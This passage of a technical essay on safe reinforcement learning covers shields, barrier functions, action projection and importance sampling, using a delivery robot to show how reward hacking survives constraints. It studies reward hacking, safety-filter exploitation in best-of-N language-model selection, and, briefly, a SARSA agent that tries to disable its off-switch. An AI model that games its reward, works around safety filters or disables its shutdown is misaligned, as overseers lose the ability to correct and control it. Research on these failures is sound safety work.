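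Many algorithms enforce the budget with a multiplier λ, which sets the penalty per unit of cost. The learner maximises J_proxy − λ(J_c − α). After each update, λ changes by a step size times (J_c − α), but never falls below zero. Suppose, as in the SaGui example, that each trip on route C counts as 1 against a budget of 0.1. Suppose also that the step size is 0.1 and that the delivery robot always switches to the best route for the current λ. Route C yields eight more logged deliveries than B, so the robot takes C until λ passes 8. Since λ rises by 0.09 per update, this takes 89 updates, or about 5,700 trips past the sensor at 64 trips per update. The robot then switches to B, λ falls by 0.01 per update, and C soon becomes the best route again. In the long run the robot takes C on every tenth batch, which meets the budget exactly.

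*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls such limits soft because the learner can visit any state during training. A hard guarantee covers every step of training and deployment. Probabilistic guarantees lie in between, and their strength depends on whether the probability applies to one step or to the whole run. If each step is safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is about 37%.

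### Checking an action before the robot takes it

A hard limit needs a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if a program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. Krasowski and colleagues allow this function to reject some safe actions, but never to accept an unsafe one. If the learner proposes a rejected action, the system can replace it with a safe one or project it onto the closest safe one. The system can also mask unsafe actions so that the learner never chooses them, which is how the first delivery example blocked route C.

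A shield is a program of this kind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an algorithm that builds one automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter the loading bay while the light is red". The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, but it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. In most of the paper's experiments, shielding also improved the learner's performance. The method suits small problems best because, according to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to construct the shield grows exponentially with the number of states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports only one known tool, Tempest, that builds shields for environments with randomness, and connects it to a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning.

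An action can lead to a safe state and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, brakes at up to 2 metres per second squared, and chooses an action every half second. At 1.3 metres from the wall, it can hold its speed for one more step without hitting the wall, but it will then be 0.3 metres away and need 1 metre to stop. An action must therefore be permitted only if the next state also has a permitted action, and so on until the episode ends.

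Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that ensures this for a moving point. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, ε an allowance for errors in perception, v the speed, B the strongest braking and T the time between decisions. The robot may accelerate at rate a if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

Dividing by 2B turns the right side of the condition into the distance the robot covers while accelerating for time T plus the distance it then needs to stop. With the numbers above and ε set to zero, the robot needs more than 2.69 metres of room to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, more than 2 metres to hold its speed, and more than 1 metre to brake. Any action that passes the test leaves enough room to brake at the next step.

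Control barrier functions apply the same idea in continuous time. The designers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and require

dh/dt ≥ −k h

for some positive k. If h is the distance to the wall in metres and k is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away but at only 0.5 from half a metre, so it never arrives. For many systems, finding the closest action that meets the condition is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Finding h is harder, especially when obstacles move. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, add that the basic version works only if the action directly affects the rate of change of h. It would fail for a robot that controls its acceleration instead of its speed, though extended versions exist.

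A predictive filter instead searches for the action closest to the learner's that can begin a plan, meaning a sequence of safe steps that ends in a terminal set. Within that set, a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the robot, the terminal set could be standing still in a clear spot. If the filter finds no plan at some later step, the robot carries out the rest of the last plan the filter found.

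All these checks rely on a model of how the environment responds. Bouvier and colleagues instead force the policy network to be affine (linear plus a constant) in a buffer next to the forbidden region, and train it to push the robot's state away from the edge there. The affine form makes the policy easy to verify without a full model of the dynamics. But the guarantee applies only after training has converged, so it doesn't stop the robot from entering the forbidden region during exploration.

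### Regions that grow as data arrive

Designers often know a small region that is safe and little about what lies beyond it. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) starts from a controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it brings the system back to an equilibrium, such as a pendulum standing upright. The method uses a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy. If the function decreases everywhere on the region where its value is below some level, the system can't leave that region. The algorithm runs experiments inside the region it has already certified, which tightens the error bounds on a statistical model of the dynamics and lets the algorithm raise the level. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) uses the approach to improve the policy as well.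 It proves that the estimated region stays inside the true one and that the experiments never cause the system to leave it, provided that the errors in the initial model are sufficiently smooth.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a simpler rule to extend the region. Each state has an unknown safety value g(s), which must be at least h. The algorithm keeps a lower bound l(s′) on the value of each state s′ and assumes that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. It adds a new state s to the region if some s′ in the region satisfies

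l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h.

If the threshold is 3, the lower bound at s′ is 5 and L is 2 per metre, every state within a metre of s′ is safe. Measurements in those states can then extend the safe region. If the starting region is safe and the bounds are correct, every state added is safe too. The bounds are correct for all states and steps at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the guarantee covers the whole run.

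A safe state is of little use if the robot can't leave it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to the safe region only if the robot can reach it safely and return safely to the existing region, even when its movements are partly random. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) keeps a set of dynamics models that shrinks as data arrive, and always acts on a pessimistic estimate of what is safe. The paper proves that, with high probability, the system stays safe while exploring as much as safety allows, up to a chosen tolerance.

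None of these certificates refers to the task reward. If g measures clearance from obstacles and there is plenty of room around the faulty sensor, the region will eventually grow to include route C. A method that explores thoroughly might take the robot there sooner. The designers could use real deliveries as the safety value, but if they could measure those on every trip, they could put them in the reward instead.

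### Testing a limit with a hack available

Hunt and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an enforced boundary prevents reward hacking. Their method, VSRL, combines a hard limit with a learner whose only input is images. An object detector, trained on one picture of each relevant object pasted onto a background, estimates where the obstacles are. A monitor then checks each action against conditions that a theorem prover has verified. If an action fails the check, VSRL replaces it with one drawn at random from the safe actions.

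They ran tests in four simulated environments, including XO, where the agent collects X's and avoids O's. In the cruise control task, a car must follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind. In goal finding, the agent must reach a target without touching any obstacle, and a collision ends the episode.

The "pointmesses" environment contains a deliberate loophole. The agent earns reward for cleaning up messes and then has to reach a goal. If it hits an obstacle, a random number of new messes replace the obstacle. An agent could therefore hit obstacles on purpose to create more messes to clean. The baseline was PPO, the same learning algorithm without the monitor. The table gives medians over at least four runs, with unsafe actions counted over all of training.

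| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The monitor blocked every unsafe action with almost no loss of reward. This is weaker evidence about reward hacking than it seems, because the monitor probably wasn't tested against a learner that had mastered the hack of smashing obstacles for reward. If PPO had learned this hack, it should have earned more than VSRL on pointmesses, but it earned slightly less. Hunt and colleagues report that both learners struggled with this task.

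Hunt and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, every state the agent visits is safe, no matter how good the learner is. The detector's error must stay below ε, the models of the agent and its surroundings must cover everything that can happen, and a safe action must always be available. The detector is a neural network, so its error could exceed ε on unusual images, and they suggest making it robust to adversarial inputs as a next step.

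### No violation and no hack

In their second theorem, Hunt and colleagues prove that if the underlying algorithm converges to the policy with the highest reward, then with the monitor it converges to the safe policy with the highest reward. They present this as a benefit because the learner loses no more reward than safety requires. But the reward in the theorem is the proxy, so if the safe policy with the highest proxy reward is a hack, the learner converges to that hack, as it can under RL-AR's convergence theorem.

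The pointmesses environment would allow such a hack if it were changed slightly so that the agent could put down a mess and pick it up for a second reward. The agent could repeat this indefinitely, far from any obstacle, and the monitor would accept every action. Anwar and colleagues mention a similar textbook example, in which a vacuum cleaner ejects dust to collect it again.

Obeying hard limits rules out reward hacking only if the limits forbid every hack. A collision limit forbids smashing obstacles but still allows a cleaning robot to dump dust and collect it again. The designers could also forbid putting messes down, but they would have to anticipate the problem, and the rule would stop the robot from emptying its bin.

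### Learning the limit from an expert

Anwar and colleagues try to infer such rules instead of writing them. They start with a reward for the main task and demonstrations by an expert who respects the unwritten limits. If the expert passes up reward that was easy to get, the actions needed to get it probably violate a limit. In their example, an expert takes a longer route over an upper bridge because a lion is on the lower one. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there on the reward alone takes the lower bridge.

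A classifier ζ(s, a) estimates whether each state-action pair is permitted, with values near 1 meaning yes. The algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current classifier, then compares its rollouts with the expert's. The classifier's values go up on what the expert did and down on what the policy did, and the two steps repeat. An extra term favours few restrictions. For rollouts τ from N demonstrations and M runs of the policy, the gradient is

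(1/N) Σ ∇log ζ(τ_expert) − (1/M) Σ ∇log ζ(τ_policy),

which is zero when the expert and the policy look the same to the classifier.

One test of the method used LapGridWorld, a rectangular track on which the agent should travel clockwise. The agent earns a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. An unconstrained agent hacks this reward by stepping on and off one dollar tile instead of going round, and earns more than the expert does. It earns 3 every two moves this way, so laps can match it only if at least half the tiles carry a dollar. From a single demonstration of 200 steps, the method learned limits that brought the agent to the expert's level of performance.

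A collision monitor would permit the back-and-forth hack, but the region learned from the expert excludes it. Whether a limit blocks a hack depends on where the boundary is drawn, and demonstrations can help to draw it. The test was easy, however, because the agent has only two actions, clockwise and anticlockwise, and the expert uses only one. A baseline adapted from imitation learning did just as well.

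In a harder test, Anwar and colleagues took limits learned with a simulated four-legged robot and applied them to a different robot with a different reward, and to the original robot with two legs disabled. Only their method's limits let the new agents perform as well as an expert. The baselines' limits prevented violations but ruled out so much else that the agents earned less reward than agents trained without any limits.

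The method has to let the policy try a hack in simulation before the classifier can learn to forbid it. The learned limit is also less firm than the theory assumes. Anwar and colleagues use a very small positive budget because the classifier's outputs never reach 1, so a budget of zero would permit no policy. *IR³* (2026) enforces a learned limit on language models in a similar way. It estimates how much of an answer's reward comes from hacking and raises a multiplier whenever the average estimate exceeds a ceiling. In both cases, the learner optimises against two approximations, the proxy reward and the limit.

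### When optimisation exploits the limit

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a setting that involves no training. A language model produces N answers, a learned safety model rejects some, and a learned reward model picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. The paper defines safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the learned safety test but violates the true safety criterion.

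Such an answer wins if it outscores every safe one. For any score t, let Ψ_safe(t) be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the test and scores above t, and let Ψ_unsafe(t) be the same for an unsafe sample that passes. The probability of safety hacking is at least

(1 − Ψ_safe)^N − (1 − Ψ_safe − Ψ_unsafe)^N,

which is the chance that no safe answer scores above t and at least one unsafe answer does. If 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the test and outscore every safe one, the bound is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500.

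Wachi and colleagues' main result is that safety hacking becomes certain as N grows if high scores are sufficiently more common among the unsafe answers that pass the filter than among the safe ones. This can happen even when the filter is accurate on average, and they construct examples in which the share of wrongly accepted answers and the average errors of both learned models are arbitrarily small. If that share is 0.1%, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of safety hacking. In a simulation where 1% of samples were unsafe but accepted, and the reward model's errors were five times as spread out on those samples, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

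The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used another classifier to stand in for the true criterion. The rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model and the same answers, it fell to 6.8%. With 256 samples, prompts with no safe answer available contributed only 1.6 percentage points to the rate under either reward model, so the difference came from how each model ranked safe answers against unsafe ones. In this test, the filter's mistakes did more harm than the selection, since about one in eleven accepted answers was unsafe before any ranking.

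Staying close to the distribution of accepted answers limits the damage. If a fraction κ of accepted answers is unsafe, and the final selection has chi-squared divergence χ² from that distribution, the rate of safety hacking differs from κ by at most

√(χ² κ(1 − κ)).

With κ at 1% and a divergence of 1, the rate can't exceed about 11%, however many samples the system draws. Even at a divergence of zero, the rate is 1%, because staying close to a contaminated set doesn't remove the contamination. The more cautious selection isn't always safer, either. With the second reward model, a method based on this bound had a rate of 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score.

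The theory covers independent samples that the system filters once, whereas a reinforcement learner adapts to the filter's decisions over thousands of updates. Wachi and colleagues think that adaptive procedures could amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but they haven't shown it. A verified safety function has an advantage because, while its assumptions hold, it can err only by rejecting safe actions. A learned filter also accepts some unsafe answers, and training reinforces those that score well.

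### Whether a boundary is easier to state than a goal

One objection is that constraints only move the specification problem. Designers who overlooked the faulty sensor when they wrote the reward will probably overlook it again when they write the limit. Anwar and colleagues' own starting point supports this. They think of most rewards as "do this task while not doing these other things", where the task is often quite easy to encode but the other things are hard to specify.

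The usual reply, made in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, is that a boundary can be much simpler than a goal. Hunt and colleagues' experiments give this some support. In XO, the monitor needs the positions of the O's but not of the X's, although the X's supply all the positive reward. They could also use the same verified model of obstacle avoidance for goal finding and pointmesses, which have different rewards, because a rule about collisions stays correct when the task changes.

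Hard limits are easier to write when they concern physical behavior than when they concern the purpose of the task. Designers can state "Don't hit anything" in terms of positions and speeds, and can check it without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. A rule like "Don't create work in order to be rewarded for it" depends on what the task is for, and writing it precisely may be nearly as hard as writing the true reward. Physical limits are well worth having, especially where a single violation does lasting damage, but many reward hacks break only rules about the task's purpose.

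Designers can also list what they permit instead of what they forbid. A robot restricted to routes that someone has driven and checked against real deliveries would avoid route C even if nobody knew about the sensor. But it would miss every good route that nobody had checked.

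## What action projection does to the gradient

A filter that replaces forbidden actions also affects what the learner learns. For continuous actions such as speed or steering, the replacement is usually the closest permitted action, an approach called action projection. If the learner proposes action a in state s, the filter carries out

Φ(s, a) = argmin ½‖ã − a‖² over all ã in U(s),

where U(s) is the set of actions permitted in that state. A permitted proposal is its own closest point, so the filter leaves it alone. U(s) should be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because then there is only one closest action.

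### Filter in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with such a filter. The simpler way treats the filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action, receives a reward and a new state, and updates as usual. If it has a critic that takes actions as input, the critic estimates the value of every proposed action, including forbidden ones. The learner keeps an unfiltered policy and can discover the filter's effects only from data.

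The alternative makes the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only permitted actions, and the gradient passes back through the filter. For a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action μ(s) instead of a distribution, the chain rule gives the gradient in each state as a product of three factors:

(critic's slope at the executed action) × (derivative of Φ at μ(s)) × (derivative of μ(s) with respect to θ).

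The middle factor is the derivative of the solution to an optimisation problem. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, computing it made training take 3.6 to 12 times as long.

### A speed limit

Suppose the delivery robot chooses a speed, which the filter caps at 1 metre per second because parcels fall off above that. The proxy reward equals the robot's actual speed. If the policy outputs 3, the robot drives at 1 and receives a reward of 1.

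With the filter in the policy, Φ(a) equals 1 for every proposal above 1, so its derivative there is zero. The update multiplies this derivative by the critic's slope, which is 1, so the product is zero and the policy doesn't change. With the filter in the environment, the reward for proposing a is the smaller of a and 1. Proposals of 1, 3 and 30 all earn the same reward, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. An accurate critic is flat above 1, so its gradient doesn't move the policy back to the permitted range.

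The zero gradient does more harm when the best action is well inside the limit. If the proxy reward were −(a − 0.5)², the best speed would be 0.5. At the executed speed of 1, the critic's slope is −1, which would push the policy toward a lower speed, but multiplying by the filter's zero derivative removes that signal too. The policy therefore keeps proposing 3, and the robot keeps driving at 1.

Random exploration restores some gradient, but it can point the wrong way. In the earlier example, where reward equals speed, suppose the policy draws its proposals from a Gaussian with mean m and a fixed standard deviation of 1. The slope of the average reward with respect to m is then the probability that a proposal falls below the cap of 1, which is 50% when m is 1 and 2.3% when m is 3. Because the slope is always positive, the learner keeps moving m away from the permitted range, though more and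 more slowly. The average reward rises from 0.60 when m is 1 to 0.99 when m is 3, because the filter reduces any proposal above the cap to 1 and a higher mean leaves fewer proposals below it.

### Along the boundary and across it

When actions have two or more dimensions, part of the gradient can pass through the filter. Suppose an action (x, y) has a forward speed x of at most 1 and an unrestricted sideways speed y. The filter moves a proposal of (3, 0) to (1, 0). If the reward's gradient there is (1, 2), the filter removes the first component, which points across the boundary, and keeps the second, which points along it. If y is also capped at 1, the filter moves a proposal of (3, 3) to the corner at (1, 1) and removes both components.

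Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the general rule. Under standard regularity conditions, the derivative of the filtered policy is the derivative of the unfiltered one multiplied by

M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ.

The columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that point along the boundary, and H measures the curvature of the projection problem. For flat boundaries H is the identity, so M = NNᵀ, which keeps the component along the boundary and removes the rest. Curved boundaries also rescale the component along the boundary. For example, if the permitted set is a circle of radius 1 and the proposal is 3 from the centre, a small sideways move of the proposal moves the executed action a third as far, so M keeps a third of that component.

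A learner that evaluates the executed action but leaves out M generally gets a biased gradient. For example, suppose x is at its cap, the reward's slope is 2 in x and 1 in y, and the policy has one parameter, which raises x and lowers y by equal amounts. Without M, the learner computes a gradient of 2 − 1 = 1 and raises the parameter. Since x can't rise any further, this only lowers y, which reduces the reward. Including M gives the correct gradient of −1.

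This correction makes the gradient accurate without bringing back the missing component. In the one-dimensional example M is simply zero.

Stochastic policies need a different correction. With m at 3, the filter places 97.7% of the probability on exactly 1, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues show that the learner can instead use the density of its proposal and the advantage of the executed action:

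∇J = E[A(s, Φ(s, a)) ∇log π(a | s)].

The advantage A is how much the action's value exceeds the state's average. To use this formula, the training program has to store the original proposal. If it treats the executed action as the learner's own choice, it introduces the same kind of mismatch that data from a planner does.

Gros and colleagues advise against projection for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the speed limit is 1 and the estimates are 10 at a speed of 3, 2 at a speed of 1, and 5 at a speed of 0.4. Projection changes the speed from 3 to 1, which has a value of 2, whereas a search within the limit could find 0.4, which has a value of 5. If the highest-valued action is a reward hack, the closest permitted action may be a poor way of doing the task.

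### When the two arrangements agree

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the policy or part of the environment. They assume that the permitted set is convex and that the filter can produce every permitted action. Under these assumptions, any policy behaves identically in both arrangements. The theorem does not establish whether training will find the best policies.

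Their second result does cover training. It applies to algorithms such as A2C, which train a stochastic policy and estimate advantages with a critic. If both arrangements start with the same parameters and use the same settings, every update is identical. The critic takes only the state as input, so it makes no difference whether the program labels an action by its proposed or executed value. In experiments, A2C without any remedy had the same average return under both arrangements in all four environments. The proof covers methods derived directly from the policy gradient, and Markgraf and colleagues leave out PPO and SAC because those add further modifications.

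For deterministic policies, the arrangements can lead to different results. Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3, a common algorithm for training such policies, on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns over seven training runs, using whichever of four weights gave the best average for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better because they are negative.

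| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| With reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Filter in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| With added policy loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| With penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse in three of the four environments, and several of those runs failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to M removing the same components at every update, whereas a learned critic is flat outside the limit only if it is accurate. An inaccurate critic can have a slope there that happens to lead the learner back.

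### Bringing proposals back inside

The most common remedy with the filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every correction:

R′ = R − w‖a − Φ(s, a)‖².

At a proposal of 3, the penalty gives the speed example a slope of −4w, so a deterministic learner returns to the limit of 1 for any positive w. With exploration, the size of w matters. If the standard deviation is 1 and w is 0.1, the mean proposal settles at 1.86, still well above the limit. Raising w to 1 lowers the mean to 0.77, but it also reduces the average reward before the penalty from 0.89 to 0.48.

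Markgraf and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. On the quadrotor task, the heaviest penalty cut corrections from 194 to 46 per test episode and improved the return. On the building task, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the navigation task, where an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, the heaviest penalty lowered the return and raised corrections from 84 to 97. Corrections may have risen because the penalty depends on the size of each one, so many small corrections can be penalized less than a few large ones.

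When the filter is in the policy, a reward penalty can't restore the gradient components that M removes. Designers can instead add the squared correction to the policy's loss, so that its gradient reaches the network without passing through the filter. This term pushes the proposed action back to the boundary but no further in, because it is zero there. It also accounts only for the current correction, whereas a reward penalty trains the learner to avoid states that lead to more corrections later.

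Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, a second critic that takes the unfiltered proposal and predicts the total of future corrections. It did better than the added loss in three environments but worse in navigation, where the best permitted actions tend to lie on the boundary. In every environment, at least one of the two did at least as well as the reward penalty with the filter in the environment.

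They also describe, but did not test, a two-step update by Pham and colleagues. The learner first updates on its proposed action, with a penalty, and then on the executed action. In the speed example, the first step discourages proposing 3, and the second attributes the outcome of driving at 1 to action 1, which removes the aliasing between the two actions.

*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) avoids differentiating the filter. According to *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023), the method first finds a better permitted action, then uses it as a target for training the policy. It finds the target with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which moves part of the way towards the permitted action furthest uphill along the critic's slope. Suppose speeds from 0 to 1 are permitted and the policy outputs 3, which the filter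 projects to 1. If the reward peaks at 0.5, the slope at 1 points towards lower speeds, and the furthest permitted speed in that direction is 0. Moving one tenth of the way there gives a target of 0.9, and training moves the policy's output from 3 towards 0.9. If the reward instead equals the speed, the target is 1.

### Taking the filter away

Markgraf and colleagues' first theorem compares returns with the filter in place, where proposing 1 and proposing 30 are equally good. Without the filter, their returns can be very different. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) measured this with simulated robots crossing a ten-metre arena. A filter corrected the robots' joint actions during training, and the training data contained no collisions. The researchers then tested each policy without the filter in 300 episodes, first with the three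 robots and four obstacles used in training, then with sixteen robots and two obstacles.

| Training method | Episodes with collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Episodes with collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
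| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

The reward subtracted 30 for hitting an obstacle or another robot, but the filter prevented every collision, so the SAC learner never incurred this penalty. It learned to reach its goals by proposing actions that would have caused crashes without the filter.

Implicit Q-learning reduces this problem by training the policy to imitate executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out well. It never rewards a forbidden proposal for the outcome of its permitted replacement. However, the filtered data contain few states in which a robot is about to crash, so the policy hasn't learned what to do when a small error leads to one. Distillation fills this gap without having to move any robots. A program generates states with robots close to obstacles or each other, computes the filter's output for a simple controller that heads towards the goal,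 and trains the policy to copy that output.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small deviations from the filter don't accumulate. In a simplified model where the policy sets each robot's velocity directly, the filter is a control barrier function with k equal to 3 per second and a safety margin of 7.5 centimetres around obstacles. As long as the policy exceeds the permitted approach speed by less than 0.225 metres per second, it never uses up the margin. Small drones running the distilled policies without a filter made 17 of 18 flights without contact. On the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening.

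Penalties on corrections worked less well in this setting. Gadipudi and colleagues adapted an existing method, CBF-RL, which penalises both corrections and violations of the filter's conditions. With three robots and four obstacles, it reduced collisions from 98.3% of episodes with SAC to 44.0%, but the robots reached only 11.4% of their goals. They reached few even with the filter on, perhaps because every route across a crowded arena passes close to an obstacle or another robot. Gadipudi and colleagues tried three values for the penalty's weight, with one training run each, so better tuning might help.

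Designers can avoid the problem by leaving the filter on during deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy with no safety term in its reward, and also deploys the policy and filter together. According to Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, adding a filter only after training often degrades performance, while training with the filter lets the controller learn to account for it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't lower the performance that training eventually reaches. But if the policy relies on the filter at every step, any failure of the filter lets forbidden proposals through.

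A learner may also find ways around a filter that lowers its reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some algorithms ignore such modifications, while others try to varying degrees to avoid those that reduce reward. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), describes a case from this work in which standard Q-learning ignores the possibility that someone will modify its later actions, but a version of SARSA, a related algorithm, takes this into account and tries to disable its off-switch. Penalising corrections could strengthen this incentive, because a robot that disables the filter avoids the penalty as well as the restriction.

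In Gadipudi and colleagues' test, the reward penalised crashes, so further training without the filter would expose the learner to that penalty and could teach it to avoid crashing. Further training would make a reward hack worse, because the reward encourages it. In the speed example, when designers remove the cap from a policy that proposes 3, the robot immediately drives at 3, its proxy reward triples and its parcels fall off. Nearly every proposal is already above the limit, so the learner doesn't have to find the hack by chance, and every update now pushes it to go faster. A policy that a penalty has brought back to exactly 1 is safer at first, but half of its exploratory proposals are still above 1, and those earn more once the cap and the penalty are gone.

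## When the controller collects the data and the learner takes the gradient

A guiding controller that drives the robot chooses every action, whereas an action filter replaces only the forbidden ones. Designers often want the controller to choose them all. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) mentions medicine and safe navigation as areas where a known expert or safe policy should gather the data because trial and error is too risky. But the learner then has to improve its policy from the controller's rollouts, and the policy gradient estimator assumes that the rollouts came from the learner's policy.

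Suppose a planner takes route A on 90% of trips and route B on 10%, and the delivery robot's learner applies the REINFORCE formula, without a baseline, as if it had chosen those trips itself. The updates stop when the learner's probability of taking each route is proportional to the planner's probability times the reward, which is 0.9 × 1 for A and 0.1 × 2 for B. The robot ends up taking B on only about 18% of trips, however long it trains, although it logs twice as many deliveries per trip on B.

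### Weighting the controller's rollouts

The standard correction multiplies and divides the exact gradient by q(τ), the controller's probability of producing the rollout:

∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = Σ q(τ) [p(τ)/q(τ)] R(τ) ∇log p(τ).

The right side is an average over the controller's rollouts, so the learner can estimate it from them:

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (R(τᵢ) − b) ∇log π(τᵢ), with wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)/q(aₜ | sₜ).

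The environment's randomness cancels out of the ratio, leaving only action probabilities. The importance weight wᵢ is large for a rollout that the learner would produce more often than the controller does. Over many batches, the estimate averages to the exact gradient if the controller has some chance of producing every rollout the learner could.

An estimate from a single batch can be far off. In an example without route C, the learner takes A on 90% of trips and B on 10%, while the planner takes A on 1% and B on 99%. Each trip on A then has a weight of 90, and each trip on B a weight of about 0.1. The same weights can be used to estimate the learner's average reward, whose true value is 1.1. A batch of 64 trips gives an estimate of 0.2 if it contains no trips on A, 1.6 if it contains one, and 3.0 if it contains two. About 53% of batches contain none.

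Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* that the variance of the importance weights equals the chi-squared divergence of the learner's rollouts from the controller's, which is 80 in this example. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty uses the same kind of divergence, so a learner that stays close to its reference also limits the variance of its importance weights.

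The variance is much larger in long tasks because the ratios multiply. If the ratio at each step has a variance of 0.1 in every state, the weight of a 100-step rollout has a variance of 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 13,800. One common remedy is to divide the weights by their sum, which introduces some bias but usually reduces the variance. Another, per-decision weighting, leaves out the ratios for actions taken after a reward, since they can't have affected it. Neither remedy solves the problem in general. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an example in which the variance still grows exponentially with the length of the rollout after normalisation. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error of per-decision weighting can double with every extra step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) report in *Understanding the Curse of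 Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that per-decision weighting isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance in tasks of finite length, though they give conditions under which it does.

A cautious controller makes the weights less reliable. Paczolay and colleagues consider two Gaussian policies with the same mean but different standard deviations. If the controller's standard deviation is 1 and the learner's is 1.4, the variance of the weights is about 2.6. Once the learner's reaches √2, or about 1.414, the variance is infinite. Designers who choose a controller for its predictable actions may therefore get data that the learner can hardly use.

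Paczolay and colleagues avoid infinite variance with defensive importance sampling, which mixes in rollouts from the learner's own policy and computes the weights against the mixture. If the learner supplies 10% of the rollouts, no weight can exceed 10. They prove that their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε³ rollouts to bring the size of the gradient below ε, compared with 1/ε⁴ for REINFORCE. But the learner then drives the robot on 640 of every 6,400 trips. If it takes route C with probability 0.001, there is a 47% chance that at least one of those 640 trips passes the faulty sensor.

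### Where the controller never goes

If the planner never takes route C, no importance weight can recover C's contribution to the gradient. The learner gets no reward for the hack, as the designers wanted, but also no evidence against it. If the planner no longer controls the robot after training, the robot may still take C once in a thousand trips.

The learner also can't discover good routes that the planner never takes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, explains that the learner may be unable to find high-reward behaviour if the data contain no examples of it, and treats this as a limit that no algorithm can overcome.

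Normalised weights can hide the problem. Suppose the data contain only A and B, and the learner takes each equally often. The normalised estimate of its average reward is 1.5 whether it never takes C or takes it on 90% of trips, because the estimate depends only on the relative probabilities of the sampled routes. Levine and Koltun used normalised weights to train a policy for a simulated walker. It walked well when they removed the policy's random noise but failed more often with the noise, and they suspected that the estimator was not sensitive enough to absolute probabilities.

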